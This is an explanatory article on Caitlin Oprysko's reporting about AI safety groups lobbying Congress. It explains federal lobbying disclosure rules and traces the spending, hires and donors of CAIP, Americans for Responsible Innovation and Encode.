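# Caitlin Oprysko's reporting on AI safety groups that lobby Congress

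## Who is Caitlin Oprysko, and what do lobbying disclosures reveal?

Caitlin Oprysko is an American journalist who reports on lobbying, the paid work of persuading Congress and federal agencies. Until 2026 she wrote POLITICO Influence (PI), a daily newsletter about Washington's lobbying industry, known as K Street. She then moved to Bloomberg, where she still covers lobbying.

PI came to cover groups that want the government to guard against serious harm from artificial intelligence. Three such groups have lobbied Congress in recent years. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a nonprofit that began in 2023, sought binding rules on the most advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an AI policy group led by Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, is an AI advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded as a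 youth organisation. Much of what outsiders can learn about such groups' dealings with Congress comes from forms that lobbyists must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). Oprysko's newsletter also drew on these forms.

### From Politico to Bloomberg

Oprysko worked on the social media desk of ABC News's Washington bureau before becoming a web producer in 2016 at Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for policy professionals. Roush (2026) reports in *Bloomberg hires Oprysko to cover lobbying* that she then worked on a team that followed spending bills and a farm bill from introduction to the president's desk, and later covered breaking news, including the 2018 midterms and the 2020 election. She was writing PI by April 2021. Roush reported the Bloomberg hire on 24 March 2026, crediting the news to Lachlan Cartwright of Breaker, but gave no starting date. Bloomberg Law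 was publishing her work by 24 June.

In that June story, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Oprysko (2026) reported that K Street took in more than $53 million from AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, and that more than 100 newcomers had hired lobbyists for the first time. The numbers came from an analysis by Bloomberg Government, a sister service. Most of the story concerned companies. Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbyists in the quarter and OpenAI $330,000, while Coretsu, a little-known startup that sells AI tools to government, paid five firms $610,000. The newcomers also included nonprofits and advocacy groups. Many of the new clients had no particular bill in mind, with some wanting government contracts and others wanting warning of what Congress or the White House might do next.

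### An edition of POLITICO Influence

The edition of 18 April 2024, *Rail lobby hires Davis* (Oprysko, 2024), is a representative example. Its lead item reported that the Association of American Railroads had hired Rodney Davis, a former Republican congressman, as an outside lobbyist. A disclosure filing showed that Davis had started the month before and that a colleague at his firm, Cozen O'Connor, was working on transportation policy for the same client. Oprysko asked the association what Cozen was lobbying on, but a spokesman declined to be specific. She instead described the political context. Rail safety bills had stalled in Congress after the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, and the association wanted some of their provisions trimmed.

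The next item introduced ARI and its first lobbyists. Later items covered TikTok, a legal settlement by the National Rifle Association, and hospitals, and mostly quoted work by Politico colleagues, The Washington Post and The American Prospect. An item under Oprysko's byline may therefore be her own reporting or a digest of someone else's.

A jobs report follows the items and records who has joined or left trade associations, lobbying firms and companies. Next are short lists of new fundraising committees. The edition ends with two long lists of filings, which that day included more than fifty new lobbying registrations and more than forty terminations. Each line has the registrant before the colon and the client after it. "Dentons US LLP: Astranis Space Technologies, Inc." means that a law firm has registered to lobby for a satellite company. When the same name appears on both sides, as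 with Leading Builders of America that day, the organisation has registered to lobby for itself with its own staff. A termination ends one registrant's work for one client, but the client may well keep lobbying through someone else.

The lists are raw data and sometimes contain errors. Politico has corrected one edition that mislabelled new registrations and another that misstated a lobbyist's foreign clients.

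PI also publishes revenue tables when firms file their quarterly reports. *Brownstein edges out Akin Gump in first quarter revenue* (Oprysko, 2021) listed the top two firms, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and Akin Gump, at $12.53 million and $12.52 million. *Divided government isn't slowing down K Street* (Oprysko, 2023) showed a wider gap, with Brownstein at $15.8 million and Akin Gump at $13.4 million.

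Sponsors pay to put their names and messages on these editions, and some of them have business before Congress. The Coalition for App Fairness, a group of app developers at odds with Apple and Google, sponsored the April 2021 edition. The Association of American Railroads sponsored the one in April 2023, a year before it was the subject of the lead item. The American Hospital Association sponsored the edition of 18 April 2024, which carried its message three times and included an item headed "Hospitals lobbied against cyber penalties". The sponsorship did not keep that item out, but one edition is weak evidence on whether sponsors affect the newsletter's coverage over the years.

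### Who has to register

Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 repealed that law and created a detailed system of reporting thresholds, which Congress amended in 1998 and 2007. Lobbyists file with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who explain how they interpret the rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The guidance does not have the force of law, and neither officer can enforce the act. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces it.

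A person is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the work includes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the person's time for that client over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official on the client's behalf about matters such as legislation. Covered officials include every member of Congress, congressional staff, the president and vice president, White House staff and other senior or political appointees. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research and planning behind them.

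A person is a lobbyist under the act only if they meet all the tests themselves. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while the other spends 25% but speaks to none. Neither is a lobbyist under the act, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns. Someone who occasionally meets senators but mostly does other work can lawfully stay off the public record.

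The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2025) and the guidance give the financial thresholds for registration in force since 1 January 2025. A lobbying firm is exempt for a client if it neither earns nor expects to earn more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. An organisation with in-house lobbyists (those on its own payroll) is exempt if its lobbying expenses are no more than $16,000 in a quarter. The earlier limits, which applied when ARI registered in 2024, were $3,000 and $14,000. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) explains that the amounts are adjusted for inflation every four years and that the limit for firms had last changed in 2013.

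These thresholds are low for any group with a Washington office. One full-time lobbyist on an ordinary salary will usually exceed the in-house limit, and fees to outside firms also count towards it. In an example from the guidance, a trade association with $10,000 of staff costs and a $7,000 bill from an outside firm has to register because the total exceeds $16,000.

A registrant has 45 days to file, starting when it employs or retains someone to make more than one lobbying contact, or when that person makes a second contact, whichever comes first. When a lobbyist joins an account that is already registered, the new name doesn't have to appear until the next quarterly report. A newsletter that relies on filings can therefore report a hire weeks or months after it happens.

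### What the forms contain

A registration, form LD-1, names the registrant, the client and each employee who is or will be a lobbyist on the account, along with the issues they expect to raise. It must also list any covered government post each lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. This is very useful to a reporter on this beat, because a lobbyist's former boss is often the news in an item. The form must also list certain foreign interests and any convictions for bribery, fraud and similar offences. An outside firm files a separate registration for every client, while an organisation that lobbies for itself files just one.

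The quarterly report, form LD-2, is due 20 days after the quarter ends. It lists the amount of money involved, the general subject codes, the specific issues and bill numbers, the active lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. A bill number alone is not enough, because the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate want a description that lets a member of the public understand the issue from the form alone. If the client cares about a single provision in a long bill, the form should identify that provision. A registrant must file every quarter until it terminates its registration, even if it did no lobbying.

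The sums in lobbying disclosures are estimates. The Lobbying Disclosure Act has no special record-keeping rules and requires only good faith and a reasonable system. Filers tick a box for amounts below $5,000 and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. The rounding is negligible for a company the size of Microsoft, but it can change a small nonprofit's quarterly total by a large fraction.

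Organisations may also differ in what they count. Under the LDA's definitions, the total covers federal lobbying, including the time of staff who are not lobbyists, such as a chief executive who flies in for one meeting or a researcher who wrote the talking points. Charities and some other filers may instead use tax-law definitions. Those definitions also cover state lobbying and grass-roots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers, and filers who use them must include both in their totals. The form has a box showing which method the filer used, and comparing two groups without checking it can mislead.

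### Counting the same money twice

The most common mistake in adding up these reports is to count fees paid to outside firms twice. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must report all of its lobbying expenses, including everything it pays lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income.

Suppose a group spends $60,000 in a quarter on its own lobbyists and $40,000 on an outside firm. The group reports $100,000 in expenses, and the firm files a separate report that names the group as its client and lists $40,000 in income. A search for the group's name returns both reports, and adding them gives $140,000, which counts the firm's fees twice. The correct total is the group's own figure, which the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate say should be greater than the fees its outside firm reports. If a group has no in-house lobbyists, it files no report of its own, so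 the firms' reports are the only record and adding them up is correct.

Figures in news stories need the same care. Oprysko reported for Bloomberg that in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 to lobby on AI-related issues and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall. The total already includes the payments to outside firms, so adding the two would count those payments twice.

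### What the forms leave out

A quarterly report shows that a lobbyist contacted the Senate, but lobbyists don't have to disclose which senators they contacted, how often or on what days. They name the bill but don't have to say whether the client wanted it passed, changed or killed. To learn the client's position, a reporter has to ask, as Oprysko did with the railways, or find it in testimony, letters and press releases.

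The form also doesn't divide the money by subject. A firm reports one income figure for each client, and an organisation reports one figure for all its lobbying, however many issues the filing lists. If a client lobbied on taxes, immigration and AI, the public cannot tell how much of the money went to lobbying on AI. An estimate like the $53 million in Oprysko's June 2026 story therefore depends on how the analysts treated filings that list AI among other issues.

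Lobbying disclosures also omit most public campaigning, at least for groups that use the LDA's own definitions. In an example from the guidance, a company that wants a bypass around a city pays one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company counts the cost of the plan as a lobbying expense, but not the advertising fees. A group could spend several times its lobbying budget on advertisements about a bill and report none of that spending on form LD-2.

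For anyone who wants to know who is behind an advocacy group, the largest gap in lobbying disclosures is donors. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes the rule in its report *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*. A registrant must identify an outside organisation that both contributes more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate do not count giving money alone as active participation. In one of their examples, an association's members each pay $30,000 a month towards its lobbying, and a member that attends the annual meeting and hands over a list of its priorities still does not have to be named on the form. Even an active contributor can be left off if the client's website lists it and the registration gives the web address, unless the contributor plans, supervises or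 controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which the guidance generally defines as 20%.

Tax law often doesn't require lobbying groups to name their donors either. A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the US tax code, is a tax-exempt nonprofit that can lobby without a fixed limit and doesn't have to publish its donors' names. A 501(c)(3) charity is also tax-exempt, but the law limits how much it can lobby. When a donor funds a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying but takes no part in the work, the donor's name won't be on the lobbying forms. It has to come from the donor's own list of grants, the group itself, or a reporter who finds out.

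## What did Oprysko report about AI safety groups?

Oprysko reported in April 2024 that ARI had registered its first lobbyist and hired two outside firms. That item, "New AI group lobbies up", is the only one she is known to have written about an AI safety group. PI's archive may well hold others on CAIP, Encode or the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit with a lobbying arm. Her other known PI items on AI lobbying are about OpenAI, and the first appeared five months before the ARI item.

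### OpenAI's first lobbyists

In *OpenAI registers to lobby*, published on 17 November, Oprysko (2023) reported from new disclosure filings that OpenAI had registered its first federal lobbyists. Tony Samp and Steven Phillips of the law firm DLA Piper had been lobbying for the company since 2 October. Samp had been the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group and had worked for Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator. OpenAI had also registered an employee, Chan Park, who started lobbying on 3 October. Park had been an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee and then a lobbyist for Microsoft.

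In December, Bloomberg Law's *Former Schumer aide on Akin team lobbying for OpenAI* also reported that OpenAI began lobbying the federal government in the fourth quarter of 2023. By then the company had added two lobbyists at Akin Gump.

OpenAI had worked with DLA Piper before the registration. Oprysko noted that her colleague Brendan Bordelon had already reported that the firm helped Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prepare in the spring to testify before a Senate subcommittee. A firm can coach a witness without contacting officials, so this kind of work may not appear in the filings.

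According to the filing, DLA Piper was lobbying for OpenAI on proposals affecting "the safe development and deployment of artificial intelligence technologies". A safety group could use the same words in its own filing while wanting rules that OpenAI opposed. Oprysko quoted the phrase but did not say which proposals OpenAI supported. Outside the filings, she found that OpenAI was still advertising for someone to lead its work with Congress.

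OpenAI pushed Altman out just before that edition was published and rehired him within days. Oprysko (2023) returned to the subject on 22 November in *How the OpenAI ouster that wasn't is playing on K Street*, this time relying on lobbyists who spoke anonymously. They told her the upheaval had not made their work on AI any more urgent. Some expected lawmakers to ask more about how AI companies govern themselves and about OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft, its investor. They disagreed about whether Altman had lost standing in Congress, and one industry source thought he had come out of his dispute with the board looking strong. Oprysko identified none of these people as working for a safety group, so readers got mainly the industry's view.

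### "New AI group lobbies up"

The ARI item ran on 18 April 2024 as the second item in an edition that led with railways. Oprysko called ARI "another upstart advocacy group" that wanted to shape future AI rules, and wrote that Carson and Gastfriend had launched it the month before. She described Carson as a former congressman and former Pentagon official, and Gastfriend as a "tech entrepreneur (and effective altruist)". Effective altruism is a movement that directs money and careers to where its members think they will do the most good, and many members prioritize the risks of advanced AI.

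Oprysko described ARI's aims by quoting Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), which had covered the launch on 6 March. ARI wanted to adapt rules that already worked in other industries with safety risks. Axios gave financial services, cybersecurity and nuclear energy as examples, and presented the plan as a reply to Silicon Valley's complaint that Washington doesn't know how to regulate AI. Axios also stated as fact that ARI did not represent industry or partisan interests. Oprysko was more careful, writing that the group was "seeking to stake out its independence" from both.

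In the rest of the item, Oprysko used the filings to report on the hires. ARI had registered its first in-house lobbyist, Douglass Calidas, in March. He was a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former senior aide to Senator Joe Manchin, both Democrats at the time. ARI had also retained two outside firms, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid and Navigators Global.

Oprysko described the outside lobbyists by their former bosses without naming them. One had been legislative director to Todd Young, a Republican senator and a leader on AI policy. Another had been chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A third had been Manchin's chief of staff, and others had been aides to important senators. A new group with no record in Washington had therefore hired people from both parties who knew the offices it most needed to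 reach.

Other records support these details. The list of new registrations at the bottom of the same edition has three entries for ARI, one for the group itself and one for each outside firm. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a page built from the filings, identifies the former Manchin chief of staff as Patrick Hayes, who had also been staff director of the Senate Democrats' steering and outreach committee. The page also lists Lisa Kountoupes, a former White House liaison to the House of Representatives, on the account.

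### "Another", "upstart" and "effective altruist"

Oprysko did not say which earlier group or groups she meant by "another". In early 2024 her colleague Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Oprysko may have meant them or a group with quite different aims, since her description covers any new organisation that wanted a say in AI regulation.

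"Upstart" seems to have been Oprysko's ordinary word for a newcomer, though it may sound dismissive. Her earlier OpenAI edition applied it to the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, which had nothing to do with AI. That conservative business group launched in 2022, partly as a rival to the US Chamber of Commerce. Bordelon's article was much harsher. Its headline called the safety groups "doomsayers", and it reported that critics saw their campaign as a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. Oprysko's item contained no such charge and quoted no critics.

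Oprysko also described Gastfriend, in two words in brackets, as an effective altruist. Six months earlier, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, had reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital, that most had links to the effective altruism movement, and that Gastfriend had co-founded one of them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was among the funders. Anyone who had followed that story would have taken Oprysko's description as a hint about ARI's connections, which would not have appeared on lobbying forms. But she gave no source for the description, applied it only to Gastfriend, and did not report who was paying for ARI.

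### Did she treat the company and the advocacy group alike?

Oprysko reported on OpenAI and ARI in nearly the same way. For each, she used new filings to identify the first in-house lobbyist and the outside firms, and she said which officials the lobbyists used to work for. She quoted no one from either organisation.

OpenAI got more space than ARI. Oprysko led with it, named both DLA Piper lobbyists, gave their starting date and quoted the filing on the issues. For ARI, she gave only the month in which Calidas registered and left out the issues listed in the filings. Readers would have learned the group's general approach from the Axios quotation, but not which bills or agencies it planned to lobby on. OpenAI's fame is probably enough to explain the difference in length.

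The item on the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce is perhaps a better comparison, because it was also a new advocacy group hiring its first lobbyists. Oprysko quoted two of them, Tim Pataki and Matt Bravo, on why the group was needed, and reported that it would oppose the Biden administration's regulations and seek lower taxes. Her item on ARI did not quote anyone making that group's case. It is unknown whether she asked for an interview, and one item on each organisation is not enough to establish a bias for or against safety groups.

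Gastfriend (2024), in *Former OMB Senior Official Joins New AI Policy Advocacy Organization*, announced on 8 May 2024 that Satya Thallam would run ARI's government affairs. Thallam had been a political appointee in the White House budget office under Donald Trump, which gave ARI another Republican link. Oprysko's description of the team was therefore out of date within three weeks. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, describes a later programme with a dozen new staff to work on AI policy in all 50 states. PI lists federal registrations, so it is of little help in following ARI's state-level work.

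### The 2026 revenue story

By June 2026 Oprysko was reporting on AI lobbying as an industry. In a Bloomberg story on 24 June, she reported a first-quarter total of more than $53 million and 100 or more newcomers, but did not name any AI safety group. She mentioned advocacy groups only as one kind of new client, alongside universities and other nonprofits. She included AI safety, with data centres and copyright, among the subjects drawing new clients to K Street.

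Four of the five people she quoted were lobbyists, from firms whose clients included Amazon, Nvidia and Apple. The fifth was the founder of Coretsu, the startup that had spent heavily on lobbying. Bruce Mehlman's firm earned more than $2.5 million from AI work in the quarter, more than any other firm. He told her that no issue in his two decades of lobbying had drawn more interest from both parties. He is well placed to know, but he also profits from that interest. Other lobbyists said that their clients were watching public worries about privacy, safety and jobs. No one from a group that campaigns on those worries appeared in the story.

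The total would also have left out much of what safety groups do, because it measured the revenue of lobbying firms, which excludes the salaries of in-house lobbyists. Such a figure could include ARI's payments to an outside firm but not the cost of employing someone like Calidas. Fees to outside firms can also be low, so a small nonprofit could be among the newcomers and barely affect the total. Oprysko reported that Lucid Bots, a drone maker, paid its firm $30,000 for the quarter and that Character AI, whose users design AI characters, paid $40,000.

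The reported 36% increase does not fit Bloomberg Government's earlier figures. If $53 million was 36% more than a year before, firms must have earned about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. Yet *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the fourth quarter of 2025 at $37.2 million and called that a record. The earlier *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* gave almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025, an average of under $31 million a quarter. The analysts may have widened their definition of AI lobbying, or included late and amended filings. Spending clearly rose, but the June figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

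### What a hiring item can establish

Reports based on new lobbying registrations come early, and they are usually reliable about who is lobbying for whom because filers are legally responsible for the information. Oprysko's ARI item appeared six weeks after the group's launch and four days before first-quarter spending reports were due, so subscribers knew whom ARI had hired before any public record showed what it was spending. The OpenAI item came 46 days after DLA Piper began lobbying, which fits the 45-day filing deadline.

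*Juul turns to Trump alum to lead DC office* (Oprysko, 2025) covered a podcast interview with Jennifer Gellie, a Justice Department official who had run the unit that enforces the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Some people who work for foreign interests can avoid registering under FARA if they register as lobbyists under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). Gellie said she would abolish that exemption by regulation if she could, because "you do not get the same transparency" from LDA filings. She was arguing for wider use of the law her former unit enforces, but her point also applies to domestic groups, which file the same LDA forms.

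The same edition included an example of paid work that did not appear in lobbying records. Pam Bondi, Trump's nominee for attorney general, had earned more than $200,000 for legal work for Pfizer through a law firm affiliated with her lobbying firm. Her lobbying clients were already public, but her work for Pfizer became public only through the financial disclosures she made as a nominee.

It is even harder to tell whether lobbying succeeded. Oprysko reported in that edition that the e-cigarette maker Juul had spent a record $4.3 million on lobbying in 2019, when the first Trump administration was considering a ban on flavoured products. Trump later backed away from a full ban. The timing suggests that the lobbying may have helped, but spending figures can't separate its effect from other influences on the decision. They also can't show whether a lobbyist persuaded an official with good information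 or by offering political help.

ARI's early months suggest that well-connected hires are weak evidence of influence. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated industry campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that was winning the argument against those who wanted strict rules for advanced AI. Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had joined it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out. By the time of the article, he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on the most advanced systems. He told Politico that being scared was not enough, and that he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop before he could legislate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* reported his remarks and noted that he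 had signed the Center's own statement on AI risk.

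## How much did the groups spend, and who paid for them?

ARI spent the most of the three groups, reporting between $1.8 million and $2.8 million of federal lobbying from its launch in March 2024 to early 2026. The range is wide because the published total may count some fees twice. CAIP had reported a little over half a million dollars by mid-2025, when it was running out of money. Encode did not register its own lobbyists until 2025, and its known spending is much smaller.

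| Group | In-house registration took effect | Lobbyists | Reported federal lobbying | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 20 November 2023 | Three in-house | About $530,000 to $560,000 by June 2025 | None named in its filings |
| ARI | 11 March 2024 | In-house staff and, over time, four outside firms | $1.83 million to $2.81 million by early 2026 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, individuals |
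| Encode | 1 March 2025 | Two in-house and, later, two outside firms | $50,000 in the second quarter of 2025; $90,000 reported by one outside firm by March 2026 | None named in its filings |

### Center for AI Policy

CAIP's staff first registered as individuals, with CAIP as their client. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, registered effective 14 July 2023, and Jakub Kraus effective 1 August. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists one quarterly report from Kraus, followed by a termination. CAIP's own registration took effect on 20 November. Two experienced congressional aides later joined Green-Lowe on its reports: Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years, and Katherine Forscey, who had advised Representative Anna Eshoo on technology.

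Legis1, a political data service, reported that CAIP spent $483,720 from December 2023 to the first quarter of 2025, including $77,591 in that last quarter. But the same article attributed $531,720 to Forscey's eight filings, which is more than its total for the whole organisation. In a later article, Legis1 reported $74,165 for the second quarter of 2025 and gave $531,720 as the group's total, but adding that quarter to the earlier total gives $557,885. The personal registrations of 2023 may have caused some of the confusion, since Legis1 counted nine filings in one article and eight in the other. CAIP had probably spent between $530,000 and $560,000 by the end of June 2025.

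An outside firm also lobbied for a client registered as the Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists four lobbyists on the account, including Cristina Antelo and Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. The firm filed two quarterly reports and then ended the engagement. The name suggests the client was CAIP, but the firm described the subject only as "issues related to artificial intelligence and technology", while CAIP's own filings nearly always used a set phrase about catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose AI. Legis1 also reported that CAIP used no outside firms. Because the match is unproven, the totals above exclude this client. If it was CAIP, and the work came after November 2023, CAIP's own reports should already include the fees.

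In spring 2025 Green-Lowe appealed to the public for money. He wrote that CAIP had failed to raise enough from traditional donors and would have to shut down unless it raised more within 30 days. It sought between $50,000 and $400,000 through Manifund, a charity that passes donations on to projects. CAIP was less than two years old and had never employed more than ten people full-time. By its own count, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

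Green-Lowe argued that people who worry about AI safety spend too much on research and too little on advocacy, because research has little effect if no one takes the resulting proposals to lawmakers. In his view, only Congress is powerful enough to override companies worth billions of dollars, and it rarely repeals its own laws, so a victory there would last. He also thought lobbying works best over several years, because congressional staff need time to get to know an organisation. He believed that closing his own organisation, CAIP, would damage those relationships and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. CAIP stood to gain if donors agreed, but the argument doesn't depend on CAIP being the best group to fund.

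The funders' reasons are mostly reported second-hand. CAIP said one reason it heard for a refusal was that third parties did not consider it a valuable funding opportunity. People who discussed the appeal disagreed about how much weight to give the refusals. One argued that large funders usually know things they are reluctant to publish, so small donors should be wary of a prominent group that every major funder has turned down. He also doubted that the work's political nature explained the refusals, because some private donors will take risks. Another gave $10,000 and thought CAIP was probably the best use of additional money.

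CAIP's tax status may have made fundraising harder. It was a 501(c)(4), and charities such as Manifund can give only limited sums to such groups. CAIP estimated that charitable money could pay for about 40% of its work, and was setting up a sister charity to receive that money. But ARI is also a 501(c)(4) and raised millions of dollars, so tax status can't be the whole explanation. CAIP is not known to have reported any lobbying expenses after June 2025.

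### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2024, with Calidas and Thallam as its staff lobbyists. Its in-house registration took effect five days after the group launched. The registration for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, one of the two outside firms in Oprysko's item, took effect on 15 March 2024, according to U.S. Senate records. ProPublica lists six people from that firm on the account, including MJ Kenny, a former deputy floor director for the Senate Democratic whip, and Leslie Zelenko, a former health department official.

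The figure of $2.81 million comes from a 2026 article by Legis1, which says ARI had spent that much since April 2024. It also gives the amounts for three outside firms:

- Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $600,000
- Mindset Advocacy, $240,000
- Navigators Global, $140,000

These fees add up to $980,000. Because ARI has in-house lobbyists, its own reports should already include the fees. If Legis1 added the firms' reports to ARI's, it counted the fees twice and the correct total is $1.83 million. If it used only ARI's reports, $2.81 million is correct.

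Judging by ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024, a total of $1.83 million looks more likely than $2.81 million. If the total runs to the end of 2025, it covers eight quarterly reports. The lower total would average about $229,000 a quarter, almost exactly what ARI reported for that quarter, while the higher one would average about $351,000. One quarter can't settle the question, though, because ARI may have spent more as Congress took up more AI bills.

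The Legis1 article also misreports the backgrounds of two lobbyists, which is another reason to treat its numbers with care. It reports that ARI hired a fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, whose two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, had no congressional experience. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* shows that both had worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's work on AI and which Cantwell chaired until 2025. Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. ARI was hiring much as it had in 2024, though Legis1 interpreted the hires as a bet on technical knowledge over connections.

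The dates also conflict. Legis1 says ARI retained the firm on 9 January 2026, while the registration gives an effective date of 19 November 2025. Hale signed the form on 11 March 2026, nearly four months after the effective date. That was well past the 45-day deadline, unless he was amending an earlier form.

ARI's revenue rose from $501,673 in 2023, before its public launch, to $5.2 million in 2024. The 2023 figure comes from Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, which draws on tax filings and lists expenses of $23,064 for that year. The 2024 figure comes from Lucido Data's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*, which also lists assets of $3.5 million. Assets grew by about $3 million during 2024, so ARI probably spent a little over $2 million that year, only part of it on lobbying.

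At the launch, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) wrote in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* that individuals "rather than" industry funded the group, to avoid conflicts of interest. Foundations have since joined them, and the group now thanks Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action on its website. It also names individual donors, among them the two founders, their wives, and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur. The page gives no amounts, and it introduces the names with "including", so the list may be incomplete.

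Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the only donor for which a sum is known. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, which the funder classed as work on potential risks from advanced AI. If the grant began in 2024, it supplied 29% of ARI's revenue that year if ARI counted half of it then, or 58% if ARI counted all of it.

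None of the donors ARI names is an AI company, so its claim to take no industry money holds in the ordinary sense. Critics can reasonably use a broader test, because a group that relies heavily on Moskovitz's foundation depends on someone who invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

### Encode

Encode registered to lobby with its own staff from 1 March 2025. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 in expenses for the second quarter, with Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen as its lobbyists. Neither had held a government post that the form requires lobbyists to disclose. Encode started with its own campaigners, whereas ARI and CAIP had both hired people with inside experience of Congress.

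Encode then hired outside firms, starting with TheGroup DC on 1 September 2025. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, lists $90,000 across three of that firm's reports, up to the first quarter of 2026. The lobbyists include David Cleary and Kwabena Nsiah. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* also lists a second firm, HillNorth, with Doug Schwartz as its lobbyist and no spending in its latest report. HillNorth may still have done some work, since a report can show no spending when the firm earned less than $5,000.

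The $90,000 is what one firm received and not Encode's whole budget for those months, and Encode's in-house reports should already include it.

Encode is a 501(c)(4), like the other two groups. Its report for the second quarter of 2025 lists no outside organisation that both paid for its lobbying and helped direct it, but that does not rule out a large grant from a foundation.

### The dispute over the donors

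Critics say that a few wealthy donors, most of them connected to effective altruism or Anthropic, fund groups that present themselves as independent. The charge predates ARI. In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes and steer them towards rules that favoured the leading AI companies. The fellowships were not lobbying, so the money did not appear in lobbying reports. They are evidence that Open Philanthropy had a wide presence in Washington, but they don't establish who funded CAIP, ARI or Encode.

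Some critics also object to foreign influence. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence American AI policy had failed to register as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out the Centre for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, a British nonprofit. All three groups covered here are American, so Cruz's complaint applies to them only as part of a broader suspicion of AI safety advocates.

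ARI says it operates "fully independently" of its donors. Its report for the third quarter of 2024 is consistent with this claim, listing no outside organisation that helped direct the lobbying. But ARI wrote both the statement and the report, and a donor can have influence without giving instructions. A group that hopes to renew a $3 million grant has reason to avoid positions its funder would dislike. No public record shows whether this incentive has changed what ARI asked Congress to do.

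CAIP's history is evidence against a centrally run campaign. If a small circle of donors had wanted CAIP to speak for them in Congress, they could have kept it open for much less than Open Philanthropy gave ARI. Instead, the donors let it run short of money. Green-Lowe also complained publicly that even Anthropic had mostly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. But CAIP's trouble surviving without a few large funders supports a weaker form of the criticism, that these funders could decide which advocates stayed in Washington without telling any of them what to say.

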